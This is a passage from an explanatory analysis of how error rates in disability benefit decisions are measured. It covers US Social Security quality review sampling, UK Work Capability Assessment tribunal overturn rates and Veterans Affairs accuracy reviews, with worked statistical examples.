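The lowest figure mainly reflects a different threshold. Judges had allowed nearly 90 percent of the few claims that the Office of Assessment allowed, so the two largely agreed on the strongest cases. The judges and the Council also disagreed about which claimants should be allowed benefits. If the Council had differed only in being stricter, it would have disagreed with judges in 16 percent of cases, but it disagreed in 31 percent.

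### Clinical panels and later work

Independent clinicians are one possible source of a better benchmark. Pincus and colleagues tested SSA's rules for mental impairments with 72 psychiatrists and 732 real claims. Half of the psychiatrists learned SSA's step-by-step procedure, and the others learned only the statutory definition and used their clinical judgment. They worked in panels of three, whose members considered each claim individually before reaching a joint decision. Each claim went to one panel of each type. The two panels agreed on 77 percent of claims, with a kappa of 0.46. When the panels thought the medical evidence was good and were confident in their decisions, agreement rose to 96 percent and kappa to 0.78.

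This is good evidence that SSA's procedure does not lead psychiatrists far from the statute in well-documented cases. It is weaker evidence about whether SSA pays the right people, because psychiatrists made both sets of decisions and could share the same professional assumptions about work. Anybody would also expect agreement on the confident, well-documented cases.

Britain used expert panels to check its work capability assessment, which decides whether people claiming an incapacity benefit are fit for work. The UK government (2013) compared the panels' opinions with the results of the official assessment and of an alternative designed by disability groups. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Govt response to WCA fourth review* concluded that the official assessment was valid overall "relative to expert opinion". That qualification matters because the panels' opinions were themselves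 judgments about capacity for work. In July 2014 the government corrected the table comparing panels with outcomes because some figures had been transposed.

Clinicians often disagree with one another, which makes panels a less firm benchmark. In *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019), four Swiss psychiatrists rated each claimant's capacity for alternative work from 0 to 100 percent. One psychiatrist interviewed the claimant and the others watched the video. The first study had 30 claimants. The second had 40, and its psychiatrists received twice as many hours of training and did their evaluations much sooner afterward.

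The researchers measured reliability, meaning how well the ratings distinguish one claimant from another, with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between claimants. The rest comes from the psychiatrists and from unexplained noise. The intraclass correlation was 0.43 in the first study and 0.44 in the second. The typical measurement error fell from 24.6 to 19.4 percentage points, but reliability hardly changed because the ratings also differed less between claimants after the extra training. In the second study, 74 percent of pairs of psychiatrists were within 25 points of each other, compared with 62 percent in the first. Most Swiss lawyers, judges and insurers in an earlier survey had wanted differences of no more than 20 points.

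A more detailed form did not solve the problem. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, examined the same psychiatrists' ratings of specific abilities, such as endurance and planning tasks. Claimants with identical average scores for functional limits received work capacity ratings from 5 to 100 percent. The psychiatrists disagreed about both the limits and what they meant for work. Agreement was closer when interviews covered more work-related topics, but claimants did not receive these interviews at random, so this shows only an association.

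Economists have estimated accuracy from what happens to applicants afterwards and what they report about themselves. John Bound's 1989 study of men whom SSA had refused Disability Insurance found that fewer than half were working later. This suggests that some refusals were wrong, but it cannot show how many, since a person can be out of work because of health, age or the local economy.

*Errors in the Social Security Disability Award Process*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Hugo Benitez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust, compares the Social Security Administration's final decisions with applicants' own reports of whether they were disabled. It describes the true error rate as unknown, and estimates that about 20 percent of people who received benefits were not disabled and about 60 percent of those refused were disabled. The estimates assume that both the decisions and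 the reports are noisy but unbiased signs of true disability. A warehouse worker might honestly call herself disabled because she can't lift boxes, although the legal test also considers whether she could do a desk job. If many applicants answer this way, the estimate of wrongful refusals is too high.

### What better review can repair

Blind re-decision can still remove one kind of error by keeping the first answer from influencing the reviewer. A reviewer who sees "light work" in the warehouse worker's file may look for evidence that supports it, and the agreement rate will then overstate how often two people would reach the same answer separately. The sealed envelopes in 1982 dealt with this problem, but they could not correct errors that came from the file or from rules that both deciders followed.

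Using several reviewers reduces the effect of individual errors. If three reviewers are each right 85 percent of the time, with independent errors, a majority vote is right about 94 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is also right 85 percent of the time. With the Swiss ratings, averaging four psychiatrists would raise reliability from 0.43 to about 0.75 if their errors were independent, but this would cost too much for millions of claims. An agency could use panels for a small sample of claims and compare ordinary decisions with the panels' decisions.

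Measuring how often reviewers agree with one another also gives the agency a standard for judging examiners. Suppose two experienced reviewers, working separately, agree on 75 percent of files. An examiner who agrees with one of them on 75 percent is doing about as well as the other reviewer, and it would be unfair to count the remaining 25 percent as the examiner's errors. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* describes a practical way to measure agreement, used in a study of medical reports on disability pension claimants. Every reviewer assessed the same 20 reports, and pairs of reviewers assessed another 240. The shared reports showed which reviewers were unusually strict or lenient, and the pairs covered a wider range of cases with fewer reviews per report.

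Evidence that never reached the file is harder to deal with. In the 1982 experiments, judges allowed 31 percent of claims when they saw only the earlier papers and 46 percent when they also had the later evidence. Several reviewers reading only the earlier papers could have agreed on every denial without discovering what was missing. To find errors of this kind, an agency has to sample claims and gather evidence again by writing to claimants' doctors, interviewing claimants or paying for examinations. The reviewers would still need rules on how much weight to give a claimant's pain, which have to come from Congress, the courts or SSA.

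## Random samples, error rates and the federal accuracy standard

The 1982 study was a single project. For routine measurement, SSA randomly samples every state agency's initial decisions each quarter, and federal reviewers check the sample. The rules for this review date from the early 1980s, when questions about accuracy caused a controversy and regulations replaced SSA's agreements with the states (Social Security Advisory Board, *Social Security and State Disability Determination Services Agencies*, 2023).

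### How the review works

Each state's quarterly sample contains about 70 allowances and 70 denials. Software picks the cases as examiners close them, before the decisions take effect. If it picks the warehouse worker's denial, a federal reviewer examines her file under the same rules as the state agency and can consult a doctor or psychologist under contract.

A disability decision passes federal quality review if it follows Social Security Administration (SSA) policy, is internally consistent, and is supported by the preponderance of the evidence in the file. The reviewer does not decide the claim afresh. If he would have limited the claimant to sedentary work, but the file adequately supports the examiner's finding that she can do light work, he must let the denial stand. SSA's *Introduction to the Federal Quality Review Process* (2020) calls overriding the examiner in such a case "substitution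 of judgment" and forbids it.

A reviewer who finds a serious error sends the case back to the state agency, which must correct it or contest the finding. The Social Security Administration (SSA)'s *Federal Quality Review (QR)* (2022) describes two routes for disputes. In participating states, SSA's central policy office rules within seven days. Otherwise, a new review team looks at the case, and the state can appeal once more if it loses.

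SSA compares each state's accuracy with a minimum every quarter. It also sets a minimum standard for speed in each of the two benefit programmes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), SSA sends a written notice to a state that misses the accuracy minimum and at least one speed minimum for two consecutive quarters. A state that misses only the accuracy minimum does not receive this notice. After the notice, SSA provides support for up to 12 months, such as extra training. If the state still falls short, the Social Security Administration's *Standards of performance* allows a partial or complete federal takeover of the work.

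### Two accuracy rates

The Social Security Administration's *Performance accuracy standard* has two measures. Performance accuracy is the share of cases that reviewers do not have to send back for more evidence or a corrected decision. The target is 97 percent and the minimum is 90.6 percent. Decision accuracy measures only whether the result was correct. Under the regulation, the 97 percent target corresponds to a decision accuracy rate of 99 percent.

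Suppose the reviewer notices that the warehouse worker's hospital record is missing, and the state agency obtains it. If the record fits the finding of light work, the case lowers performance accuracy but not decision accuracy. If it shows that she can do only sedentary work, the denial becomes an allowance and the case lowers both rates.

SSA's instructions to reviewers soften this rule. A reviewer who thinks a missing document is unlikely to reverse the decision can treat the gap as a technical matter, which affects neither rate. The regulation's example of a performance error is a missing item that makes no difference to the result, so the instructions seem to define the term more narrowly than the regulation does.

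SSA calculates decision accuracy from a "net error rate", which the Social Security Administration's *DDS Quality Performance Standards* (2024) defines as follows:

net error rate = (decisions changed after review + faulty cases not corrected within 90 days of the quarter's end) ÷ cases reviewed

If reviewers send back 10 of 140 cases, performance accuracy is 92.9 percent (130 ÷ 140). If three of those 10 decisions change and another is corrected late, decision accuracy is 97.1 percent (136 ÷ 140).

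The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives a national decision accuracy of 97.8 percent for fiscal year 2025. Applied to all 2.36 million initial claims, the net error rate of 2.2 percent comes to about 52,000 decisions. SSA reported that it had met its target of 97 percent, but the regulation gives that percentage for performance accuracy. For decision accuracy it gives 99 percent, which is above the reported figure. SSA's 2024 manual lists both percentages under decision accuracy. The national figure also cannot show whether states met the 90.6 percent minimum, which applies to performance accuracy, the stricter measure.

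The same report lists decision accuracy among its discontinued performance measures. The reviews continue, since SSA updated its instructions for them in March 2026, but the annual plan no longer includes an accuracy target for the state agencies. SSA expects the agencies to complete 312 cases per work year in 2026 and 332 in 2027, up from 276 in 2025. It has also cut its regional offices, which had primary responsibility for overseeing the state agencies, from ten to four. The 20 percent increase in expected output over two years is a good reason to keep an accuracy target.

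### What 140 cases can show

Ten errors in 140 cases give an estimated error rate of 7.1 percent. A different 140 cases from the same quarter might have contained seven or 14 errors. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If SSA drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The simplest formula for the margin on either side of the estimate is:

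margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the estimated error rate and n is the number of cases. For ten errors in 140 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval is 2.9 to 11.4 percent. The Social Security Administration publishes margins of this kind with its state results. In its example, an accuracy rate of 94.2 percent with a margin of 3.19 points means a true rate between 91.0 and 97.4 percent.

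This formula works poorly when errors are rare. It can produce limits above 100 percent accuracy, which SSA then has to correct by hand. The Wilson interval, which allows for lopsided uncertainty when error rates are near zero, gives 3.9 to 12.6 percent for the same ten errors.

The minimum of 90.6 percent allows an error rate of up to 9.4 percent, which lies inside that interval, so the sample cannot show whether the state met the standard. By the Wilson formula, a sample of 140 shows that a state is within the limit if it contains six or fewer errors, and outside it if it contains 20 or more. Seven to 19 errors are inconclusive.

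SSA has to compare each state's estimated accuracy with the federal minimum. If all 140 cases counted equally, a state would pass with 13 errors and fail with 14. A state with a true error rate of 8 percent, which is within the limit, would fail about 23 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 12 percent would pass about 20 percent of the time.

Requiring two failed quarters in a row reduces false alarms. The state with 8 percent errors would fail both about 5 percent of the time. But the rule would also miss the state with 12 percent errors more often, because that state would pass at least one of the two quarters about 36 percent of the time.

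Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. If the state has 40 errors in a full year's 560 cases, the interval narrows to between 5.3 and 9.6 percent, still just short of proving that the state met the standard. The number of claims the state decides makes almost no difference to the margin, so a sample of 140 is about as informative for a state with 200,000 decisions as for one with 10,000.

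SSA has published annual net accuracy rates for each state since fiscal year 2007. Small differences between states mean little because, if all 52 agencies had a true accuracy of 97.8 percent, chance alone would spread their annual results from a little over 96 percent to about 99 percent. The national rate is much more precise because it combines about 29,000 cases.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate were 1 percent, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases in a row would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. So after 300 cases without an error, an auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases. A quarterly sample of 140 cases without an error would put the upper limit at about 2 percent, so it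 could not establish the 99 percent decision accuracy in the regulation.

### Weighting allowances and denials

SSA draws equal numbers of allowances and denials although states deny more claims than they allow. This guarantees enough of each kind to study, but a simple count of errors would give allowances too much influence. SSA corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of all decisions:

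overall error rate = (share allowed × error rate among allowances) + (share denied × error rate among denials)

Suppose a state allows 40 percent of claims, and reviewers find two errors in 70 allowances and eight in 70 denials. The error rates are 2.9 and 11.4 percent, and the weighted rate is 0.4 × 2.9 + 0.6 × 11.4 = 8.0 percent. If reviewers instead found eight errors in the allowances and two in the denials, the weighted rate would be 6.3 percent. The unweighted rate is 7.1 percent in both cases.

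The margin needs weights too. With subscript A for allowances and D for denials, W for each group's share of all decisions, p for its error rate and n for the number reviewed, it is:

margin = 1.96 × √(W_A² × p_A × (1 − p_A) ÷ n_A + W_D² × p_D × (1 − p_D) ÷ n_D)

In the first example this comes to 4.7 points, and the denials account for nearly all of it.

A single weighted rate can hide a large difference between allowances and denials. In fiscal year 2001, net accuracy was 98.3 percent for allowances and 94.7 percent for denials, according to the Social Security Administration's *FY 2003 Performance and Accountability Report*. Denials were about three times as likely to be wrong. SSA reported the two rates separately until 2003 and then combined them. The 97.8 percent rate for 2025 is combined, so it could hide a similar gap.

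### What each kind of sample can answer

| Sample | How reviewers get the cases | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every decision has the same chance of selection | What share of all decisions contain errors? |
| Stratified | By chance, within chosen groups | What is the error rate in each group and, after weighting, overall? |
| Targeted | A person or model picks cases that look likely to be wrong | Are these suspect cases wrong, and can the agency correct them? |

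The federal review of state unemployment appeals uses an unstratified random sample. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2019) sets the sample size at 40 appeal decisions a quarter for states with at least 40,000 appeals in the previous year, and 20 for the rest. Even if all 20 decisions had no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 14 percent. Because the sample is unstratified, the mix of cases is also left to chance, and a small group of decisions may hardly appear.

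The Social Security Administration (SSA) runs targeted reviews alongside its random sample. Its *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) describes a targeted denial review, in which a statistical model selects denials with features often associated with errors. States must correct the errors found, but those errors do not count against their accuracy rates. SSA also uses a model to select allowances for pre-effectuation review, its check before the first payment.

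Suppose a state issues 100,000 denials, a model flags 10,000 of them, and reviewers find that 20 percent of the flagged cases are wrong. If the error rate among the other 90,000 is 1 percent, the overall rate is 2.9 percent, and if it is 10 percent, the overall rate is 11 percent. Reviewers cannot determine the overall rate by checking flagged cases, however many they check, because nobody has looked at the others. A rising error rate in the targeted sample might even be good news, if the model had become better at finding mistakes.

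An auditor can combine random and targeted sampling by selecting suspect cases at a higher rate than other cases. As long as every case has a known chance of selection, the auditor can weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Appealed cases do not have a known chance of selection, because claimants choose which decisions to contest.

### How far to trust the federal rate

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. It assumes that reviewers classify every sampled case correctly, which critics have long doubted. In 1994, when SSA was reporting that at least 94 percent of state decisions were accurate, *Social Security Disability*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, noted that many people questioned the figure. GAO pointed out that the rate depended on how SSA chose to measure errors, and that the review was not designed to catch wrong judgments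 unless they were clearly wrong.

That criticism still applies, because the instructions still forbid reviewers to substitute their own judgment for the examiner's. The rule is reasonable for assessing examiners, who should not be penalized for defensible decisions. But it makes the accuracy rate look more reassuring than it is, since many of the disagreements found in 1982 would count as correct decisions under it. Today's reviewers also see the original decision before they assess the case, which the 1982 reviewers did not.

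The reviews are also of limited use for finding out why errors happen. GAO's *Actions Needed by SSA to Ensure Disability Medical Consultants Are Properly Screened* (2021) examined whether consultants who are paid per case make more mistakes. In the random samples for 2017 to 2019, the average rate of errors involving medical evidence was 3.7 percent in states that paid consultants per case or action and 3.3 percent in states that paid them by the hour or by salary, a difference that was not statistically significant. SSA does not record whether an error was the consultant's or the examiner's, so GAO could only compare whole states. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to establish a link, which does not rule one out.

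Reviewers in different parts of the country may also apply different standards. Each SSA region used to have its own review branch. GAO found in *Quality Assurance Independence* (1994) that the branches' place in the organisation compromised their independence, and in its other 1994 report it urged SSA to make sure reviewers used the accuracy standards effectively. If, for identical work, a strict office found errors in 11 percent of cases and a lenient one in 7 percent, a state would pass or fail depending on which office checked it.

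The Social Security Administration (SSA) has since loosened the link between regions and reviewers, and its instructions allow any review office to check any state's electronic cases. If SSA spreads each state's cases widely, strict and lenient offices affect all states more equally, which makes comparisons between states fairer but does not make the offices agree. The central policy office can impose a common reading of the rules, but only in disputes that reach it. States have reason to contest errors they think a reviewer wrongly cited but no reason to report errors a reviewer missed, so these disputes correct excessive strictness more often than excessive leniency.

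SSA could measure the differences between review offices by giving several of them the same few hundred files, much as the study of pension reports did with its reviewers. The results would indicate how much of a state's score depends on who reviews its files, which SSA's published margins of error leave out.

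## Tribunal overturn rates as a measure of error

An appeal tribunal's overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that it reverses, looks like an independent measure of error because the tribunal, unlike SSA's quality reviewers, does not work for the agency whose decisions it checks. People in Britain often use the rate that way when they argue about the Work Capability Assessment (WCA), the test of whether illness limits a claimant's ability to work.

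### From assessment to tribunal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) introduced the WCA in 2008 with Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people too ill to work. It now uses the test mainly for Universal Credit, the means-tested benefit for people of working age. If the warehouse worker claimed in Britain, she would fill in a questionnaire about what she can do. Unless the paperwork was enough to decide the claim, a contractor's health professional would then assess her in person, by telephone or by video. The contractor would send a recommendation to a DWP official, who would decide. Claimants score points for difficulty with set activities, such as walking or coping with change, and 15 points normally establish limited capability for work. The test does not count her age, schooling or past jobs, which weigh heavily in the American tables.

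The official can find her fit for work, or find that she has limited capability for work and must prepare for a job. The most generous finding is that she also has limited capability for work-related activity, so she does not have to prepare for a job. This finding adds £217.26 a month to most new claimants' Universal Credit, according to *Welfare reform health and disability benefits*, a guide from the charity Child Poverty Action Group.

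A claimant who disagrees with a decision usually has to ask DWP to look at it again, a step called mandatory reconsideration. If that fails, she can appeal to the Social Security and Child Support Tribunal, where a judge and a doctor normally hear WCA cases and decide them afresh. Since a High Court ruling in July 2020, some people whom DWP finds fit for work have been able to appeal without asking for reconsideration first.

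### What the official figures cover

DWP made 4.6 million WCA decisions for Universal Credit between April 2019 and February 2026, according to its *Universal Credit Work Capability Assessment statistics, April 2019 to March 2026* (2026). It put 72 percent of these claimants in the most generous category and 16 percent in the middle one, and found that 12 percent did not have limited capability for work. The 12 percent figure understates how often new assessments end in refusal, because many of these claimants had moved from ESA and kept their status without being reassessed. In the three months to February 2026, when fewer people were moving from ESA, DWP found no limited capability in about 25 percent of initial decisions.

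DWP does not yet publish reconsideration or appeal results for these decisions. Its release strategy, *Universal Credit Work Capability Assessment statistics*, leaves them to a later phase. The fullest record therefore comes from ESA, which now handles far fewer claims. DWP's *ESA* (2025) follows 5.4 million claims that began between October 2013 and September 2024.

| Stage | Number | Changed at this stage |
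|---|---|---|
| Completed assessments | about 3.6 million | |
| Reconsiderations | 410,000 | 17% |
| Completed appeals | 100,000 | 66% |

The table leaves out people who went straight to the tribunal after the 2020 ruling. ESA claims that began in the first three months of 2024 led to only 180 appeals against fit-for-work findings, of which 46 percent succeeded.

The tribunal's own figures are more recent but less specific. It disposed of 31,000 social security appeals between April and June 2026, 65 percent of them at a hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At those hearings it overturned 60 percent of decisions. The rate was 67 percent for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, 46 percent for ESA and 45 percent for Universal Credit. The Universal Credit figure covers all disputes, including those unrelated to the WCA.

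The government plans to abolish the WCA and give the extra Universal Credit payment to people who qualify for the daily living part of PIP, which depends on how disability affects everyday life. The change needs an Act of Parliament, and CPAG gives 2028/29 as the estimated date. Ministers wanted to see the results of the Timms Review of PIP first. The review reported on 24 November 2026 and recommended replacing PIP with a reformed benefit and a new assessment. The government immediately accepted its recommendations on fast-track claims and fewer award reviews. According to FE News' *Government accepts fast track and fewer PIP reviews*, it has also promised a White Paper in the new year and legislation in 2027. Abolishing the WCA is still government policy, but nobody yet knows which test will replace it.

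Meanwhile, DWP intends to reassess more existing claimants under the old assessment and to raise the share of assessments done face to face from 13 percent in 2024 to 30 percent. Benefits and Work, an advice site for claimants, infers from a freedom of information request in *WCA still going in 2031* that reassessments will peak in 2031, which would be hard to reconcile with abolishing the assessment by 2029.

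### Are most decisions wrong?

A common argument moves from the overturn rate to the quality of the whole system.

1. Tribunals overturn most of the decisions that claimants appeal.
2. A decision that a tribunal overturns was wrong.
3. Decisions that nobody appealed are wrong about as often as the appealed ones.
4. Therefore most decisions are wrong.

Tribunals still overturn most PIP decisions that reach a hearing, but no longer most ESA or Universal Credit decisions. The overturn rate also covers only appeals that reach a hearing, and many end earlier because the claimant withdraws or DWP changes its own decision. DWP did so in 45 percent of appeals against PIP award reviews decided between 2021 and 2025, according to its *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*. If DWP concedes its clearest mistakes early, the tribunal hears weaker appeals, and the overturn rate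 can fall even though DWP made just as many mistakes.

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about decisions that nobody appealed. Claimants with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make unappealed refusals more accurate than appealed ones. But some people don't appeal because they are too ill, too frightened of the process or unable to find an adviser, and their cases may be just as strong. Appeal figures can't show which effect is larger.

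Suppose DWP refuses 1,000 claims. Claimants appeal 300 of the refusals and the tribunal overturns 180, a rate of 60 percent. If the tribunal is always right, 180 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 120 were correct. Nobody has examined the other 700. The overall error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates weighted by group size, as SSA does with allowances and denials, so it depends on how many of the 700 were wrong.

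| Error rate among the 700 | Wrong refusals in total | Error rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 18% |
| 10% | 250 | 25% |
| 30% | 390 | 39% |
| 60% | 600 | 60% |
| 100% | 880 | 88% |

The true error rate could lie anywhere from 18 to 88 percent. It equals the overturn rate only if the 700 refusals that were not appealed contain errors in the same proportion as the 300 that were. The 70-point gap between the limits is the share of refusals that nobody appealed, so a more accurate tribunal would hardly narrow it. If the tribunal had wrongly decided a tenth of the appeals it allowed and a tenth of those it dismissed, the limits would move only to 17.4 and 87.4 percent.

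These proportions are realistic. In the ESA figures, DWP left about 340,000 reconsidered decisions unchanged, and claimants completed 100,000 appeals, or roughly three for every ten unchanged decisions. If every revision and overturn corrected a mistake, about 136,000 of the 410,000 disputed decisions were wrong, or 33 percent. If all the decisions that claimants stopped disputing after reconsideration were wrong too, the figure would be about 92 percent. This calculation assumes that nobody whose decision DWP revised went on to appeal, and it omits everyone who never asked for a reconsideration.

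The choice of denominator also explains why quoted figures for the same benefit can differ so much. Tribunals overturned 67 percent of the PIP decisions they heard in the spring of 2026, but DWP calculates that hearings overturned 3 percent of initial PIP decisions. The smaller figure includes people who got what they asked for, and it is a minimum estimate of error because it counts every decision that never reached a hearing as correct.

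An agency can cheaply narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of the cases that nobody appealed. If reviewers found 30 wrong refusals in a sample of 200 from the 700, the estimated error rate among the 700 would be 15 percent, with a margin of about five points. The overall rate would be between 25 and 32 percent. Remand rates in veterans' cases need the same correction, because veterans also choose which decisions to appeal.

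### Why tribunals reach different answers

Even a correctly decided appeal can overturn a decision that was reasonable when the official made it, because the tribunal usually hears from the claimant, while the official works from a questionnaire and a report. This difference in evidence can matter a great deal, as the 1982 experiments with American judges suggested.

Health can also change during the wait. Social security appeals that ended in the spring of 2026 had taken 37 weeks on average. By law, a British tribunal has to judge the claimant's circumstances as they were on the date of DWP's decision, so if the warehouse worker's back got worse afterwards, she should make a new claim. But the panel sees her as she is now and has to work out how she was nine months earlier. An American judge can take the deterioration into account directly.

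A good adviser affects the result by finding out which activities score points and asking the claimant's doctor for a letter about them. Advisers with little time also choose the cases they expect to win, so a higher success rate among represented claimants would not by itself measure what the help achieved. Finally, the panel may interpret the same evidence differently from the official. If the contractor's report records that the claimant walked slowly from the waiting room, an official may treat this as evidence that she can walk far enough, but the doctor on the panel may disagree.

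Tribunals have recorded short reasons for their decisions in some periods, although the current quarterly bulletin reports overturn rates without reasons. The most common recorded reason was convincing oral evidence from the claimant. Others were new documents and the tribunal reaching a different conclusion from substantially the same facts. Ministers have used these records to defend the original decisions, arguing that officials cannot weigh evidence they have never seen. Disability charities and members of Parliament answer that oral evidence is mostly claimants describing their own daily lives, which assessors were supposed to ask about.

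DWP's experience with reconsideration partly supports the critics. In every month until October 2019, it revised fewer than half of disputed ESA decisions. Since May 2020 it has revised about two-thirds, and it attributes the rise partly to gathering more oral and written evidence at that stage. So DWP could have obtained at least some of the missing evidence itself. The comparison is rough because monthly requests fell from a peak of 22,000 in 2017 to fewer than 500, and the mix of cases changed.

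Recordings could help settle the dispute. The government is preparing to record assessments as standard, partly so that claimants can use the recordings in appeals. A reviewer could check whether the warehouse worker told the assessor about her pain and he left it out, or whether he never asked. Both would be faults in the assessment, but with different remedies. If she gave the assessor a very different account, the overturn would be weak evidence against the original decision.

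### Who appeals: Hausman's immigration study

David Hausman's *The Failure of Immigration Appeals* (2016) studies how selection works in American immigration courts. Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport someone, and the person can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal court. Hausman found that some judges were up to three times as likely as colleagues in the same court to order deportation, and that appeals did not make the results more uniform.

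His explanation is that harsher judges ordered more people deported before they had found a lawyer or applied for permission to stay. People without lawyers rarely appealed, so the appeal bodies seldom reviewed the cases in which a harsh judge had made the most difference.

Two judges can have the same overturn rate even when one orders twice as many deportations. In an invented example, a harsh judge orders 80 of 100 people deported, 60 of them early and without a lawyer. None of those 60 appeals, while the other 20 all appeal and four win. A milder colleague orders 40 of 100 deported, and 20 of them appeal and four win. Both judges have an overturn rate of 20 percent.

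Immigration cases differ from benefit claims in many ways, and British officials do not control a claimant's access to advice as a judge can by hurrying a case. But DWP also refuses some people before anyone has assessed them, because they did not return the questionnaire or attend the appointment. In the three months to April 2025, such refusals made up only 7 percent of ESA reconsiderations, and DWP revised about 70 percent of them. That is about 35 decisions, too few for a firm conclusion. The number of people who accepted such a refusal without challenging it would be more informative.

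### Using overturns to find faults

Overturned decisions are still useful to an agency, because each one is a real case with an identifiable point of disagreement. Together they form a targeted sample, picked by claimants, that managers can sort by type of decision, assessment centre and disputed activity. In the same three months, DWP revised 73 percent of the fit-for-work findings that claimants disputed, compared with 45 percent of disputed decisions about which ESA group a claimant belonged in. That is a reason to examine fit-for-work findings first. If tribunals keep awarding points for coping with change, managers can read the reports to see whether assessors asked about it.

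An overturn rate should be reported with the number of decisions made. If two centres each make 1,000 decisions, and one loses five of ten appeals while the other loses 50 of 100, both have an overturn rate of 50 percent, but the second has ten times as many known errors. Once managers find a pattern in the overturned decisions, they can review a random sample of similar unappealed decisions to learn how widespread the error is and which claimants are owed a correction.

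DWP has a chance to do this in a trial that began in March 2026. Health professionals in the trial record facts about PIP claimants without recommending a score, and DWP staff make the whole judgment. By June it covered about 4 percent of PIP assessments, and in October the minister said that DWP had not yet assessed its effect on reconsiderations and appeals, according to CPAG. The overturn rate alone could mislead DWP, because if clearer decisions persuade people with weak cases not to appeal, the remaining appeals will be stronger and the rate may rise even though decisions have improved. A better test would compare overturns per 1,000 decisions inside and outside the trial, and have staff decide a random sample of cases from each again without seeing the original decision.

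## Reported accuracy in veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reviews random samples of its disability decisions and publishes the resulting accuracy rates. An independent court reviews some of the same decisions when veterans appeal. Researchers have used both sets of results to check whether the published rates are believable and whether VA's reviews improved its decisions.

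### Two stages and two definitions of error

VA pays compensation for injuries and illnesses that military service caused or made worse. Unlike Social Security, it pays for partial disability, and a veteran with a job can still qualify. Suppose a former soldier claims for a damaged knee, back pain, hearing loss, tinnitus and depression. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) reports an average of about five conditions per claim. A rater at a regional office of the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) decides whether her service caused or worsened each condition and how disabling it is, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The rater then combines these ratings into one figure, which determines her monthly payment.

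A claimant who thinks the decision is wrong can ask the Veterans Benefits Administration to look at it again or appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The Board's judges, with attorneys who draft decisions for them, complete around 100,000 appeals a year. The claimant can then go to the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is outside VA and considers no new evidence. The court can affirm, reverse or remand the Board's decision.

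VBA and the Board, like SSA, tell their reviewers not to record an error over a mere difference of judgment. In an example the Board gave GAO, an adjudicator doubts a veteran's story because the veteran dated the same back injury to both 1951 and 1953. A reviewer who thinks the discrepancy is trivial still has to pass the decision.

The Board used to count more kinds of mistake. Under the programme it started in 1998, a decision failed if it had a deficiency in any of six areas: issues, evidence, law, explanation, due process and format, which included grammar and spelling. In fiscal year 2001, 87 percent of decisions passed. When the Board left out format errors at GAO's request, the figure rose to 92 percent. VA then agreed to count only substantive errors, which GAO described as those likely to lead the court to reverse or remand. This was sensible, since a spelling mistake does not harm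 a veteran, but leaving out format errors raised the reported accuracy rate by five points without improving any decision.

By the time GAO published *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board's reviewers were looking only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". A mistake counted only if a majority of the review attorneys, as well as their chief, agreed that it met the Board's written definitions.

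| | Regional offices (VBA) | Board of Veterans' Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers check | A random sample of claims | A random sample of draft decisions, about 300 a month |
| What counts as an error | A substantive mistake, but not a difference of judgment | An "undebatable" mistake in service, procedure, fact or law |
| Unit | Each medical issue, and separately the whole claim | The whole decision |
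| Target | 98% by issue | 92% |
| Recent rate | 94% by issue, 84% by claim (May 2026) | 91.9% (newer appeals, fiscal year 2022) |

The recent VBA figures come from The War Horse, a news site that covers military life. The rates by issue and by claim can differ so much because a single mistake makes a whole claim count as wrong. If 100 veterans each claim for five conditions and raters get 30 of the 500 issues wrong, the accuracy rate by issue is 94 percent. The rate by claim could be anywhere from 70 percent, if the mistakes are in 30 different claims, to 94 percent, if they are all in six. A claim rate of 84 percent would mean 16 faulty claims with about two mistakes each.

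The claim rate is closer to what the former soldier wants to know, which is whether VA decided her case correctly. If that rate held for the 3 million claims VA completed in fiscal year 2025, about 480,000 of them would contain at least one mistake. VA's 98 percent target applies to the issue rate, which is also the rate officials usually quote.

### A randomised test of the Board's reviews

For more than a decade, a random sample of the Board's draft decisions received an extra check. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used this random selection as a natural experiment, with the Board's records on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Ames and colleagues used the same experiment in their article on due process. David Ames, who co-wrote both, had been in charge of the reviews.

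The Board randomly selected 5 to 10 percent of draft opinions. A team of full-time attorneys read them, and when they found a legal error they wrote a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce remands. Because the selection was random, reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have been equally good on average before review. If the reviews worked, veterans would have appealed the reviewed decisions less often, or the court would have sent them back less often.

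The researchers found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands, and they describe their estimates as precise. The large sample explains the precision. If the team saw 5 percent of 600,000 drafts, it reviewed about 30,000. GAO estimated that veterans appealed about 10 percent of Board decisions in 1999 and 2000. At that rate, the margin of error for the difference in appeal rates between reviewed and unreviewed cases would be about 0.35 percentage points, so the study would probably have detected a fall from 10 to 9.5 percent.

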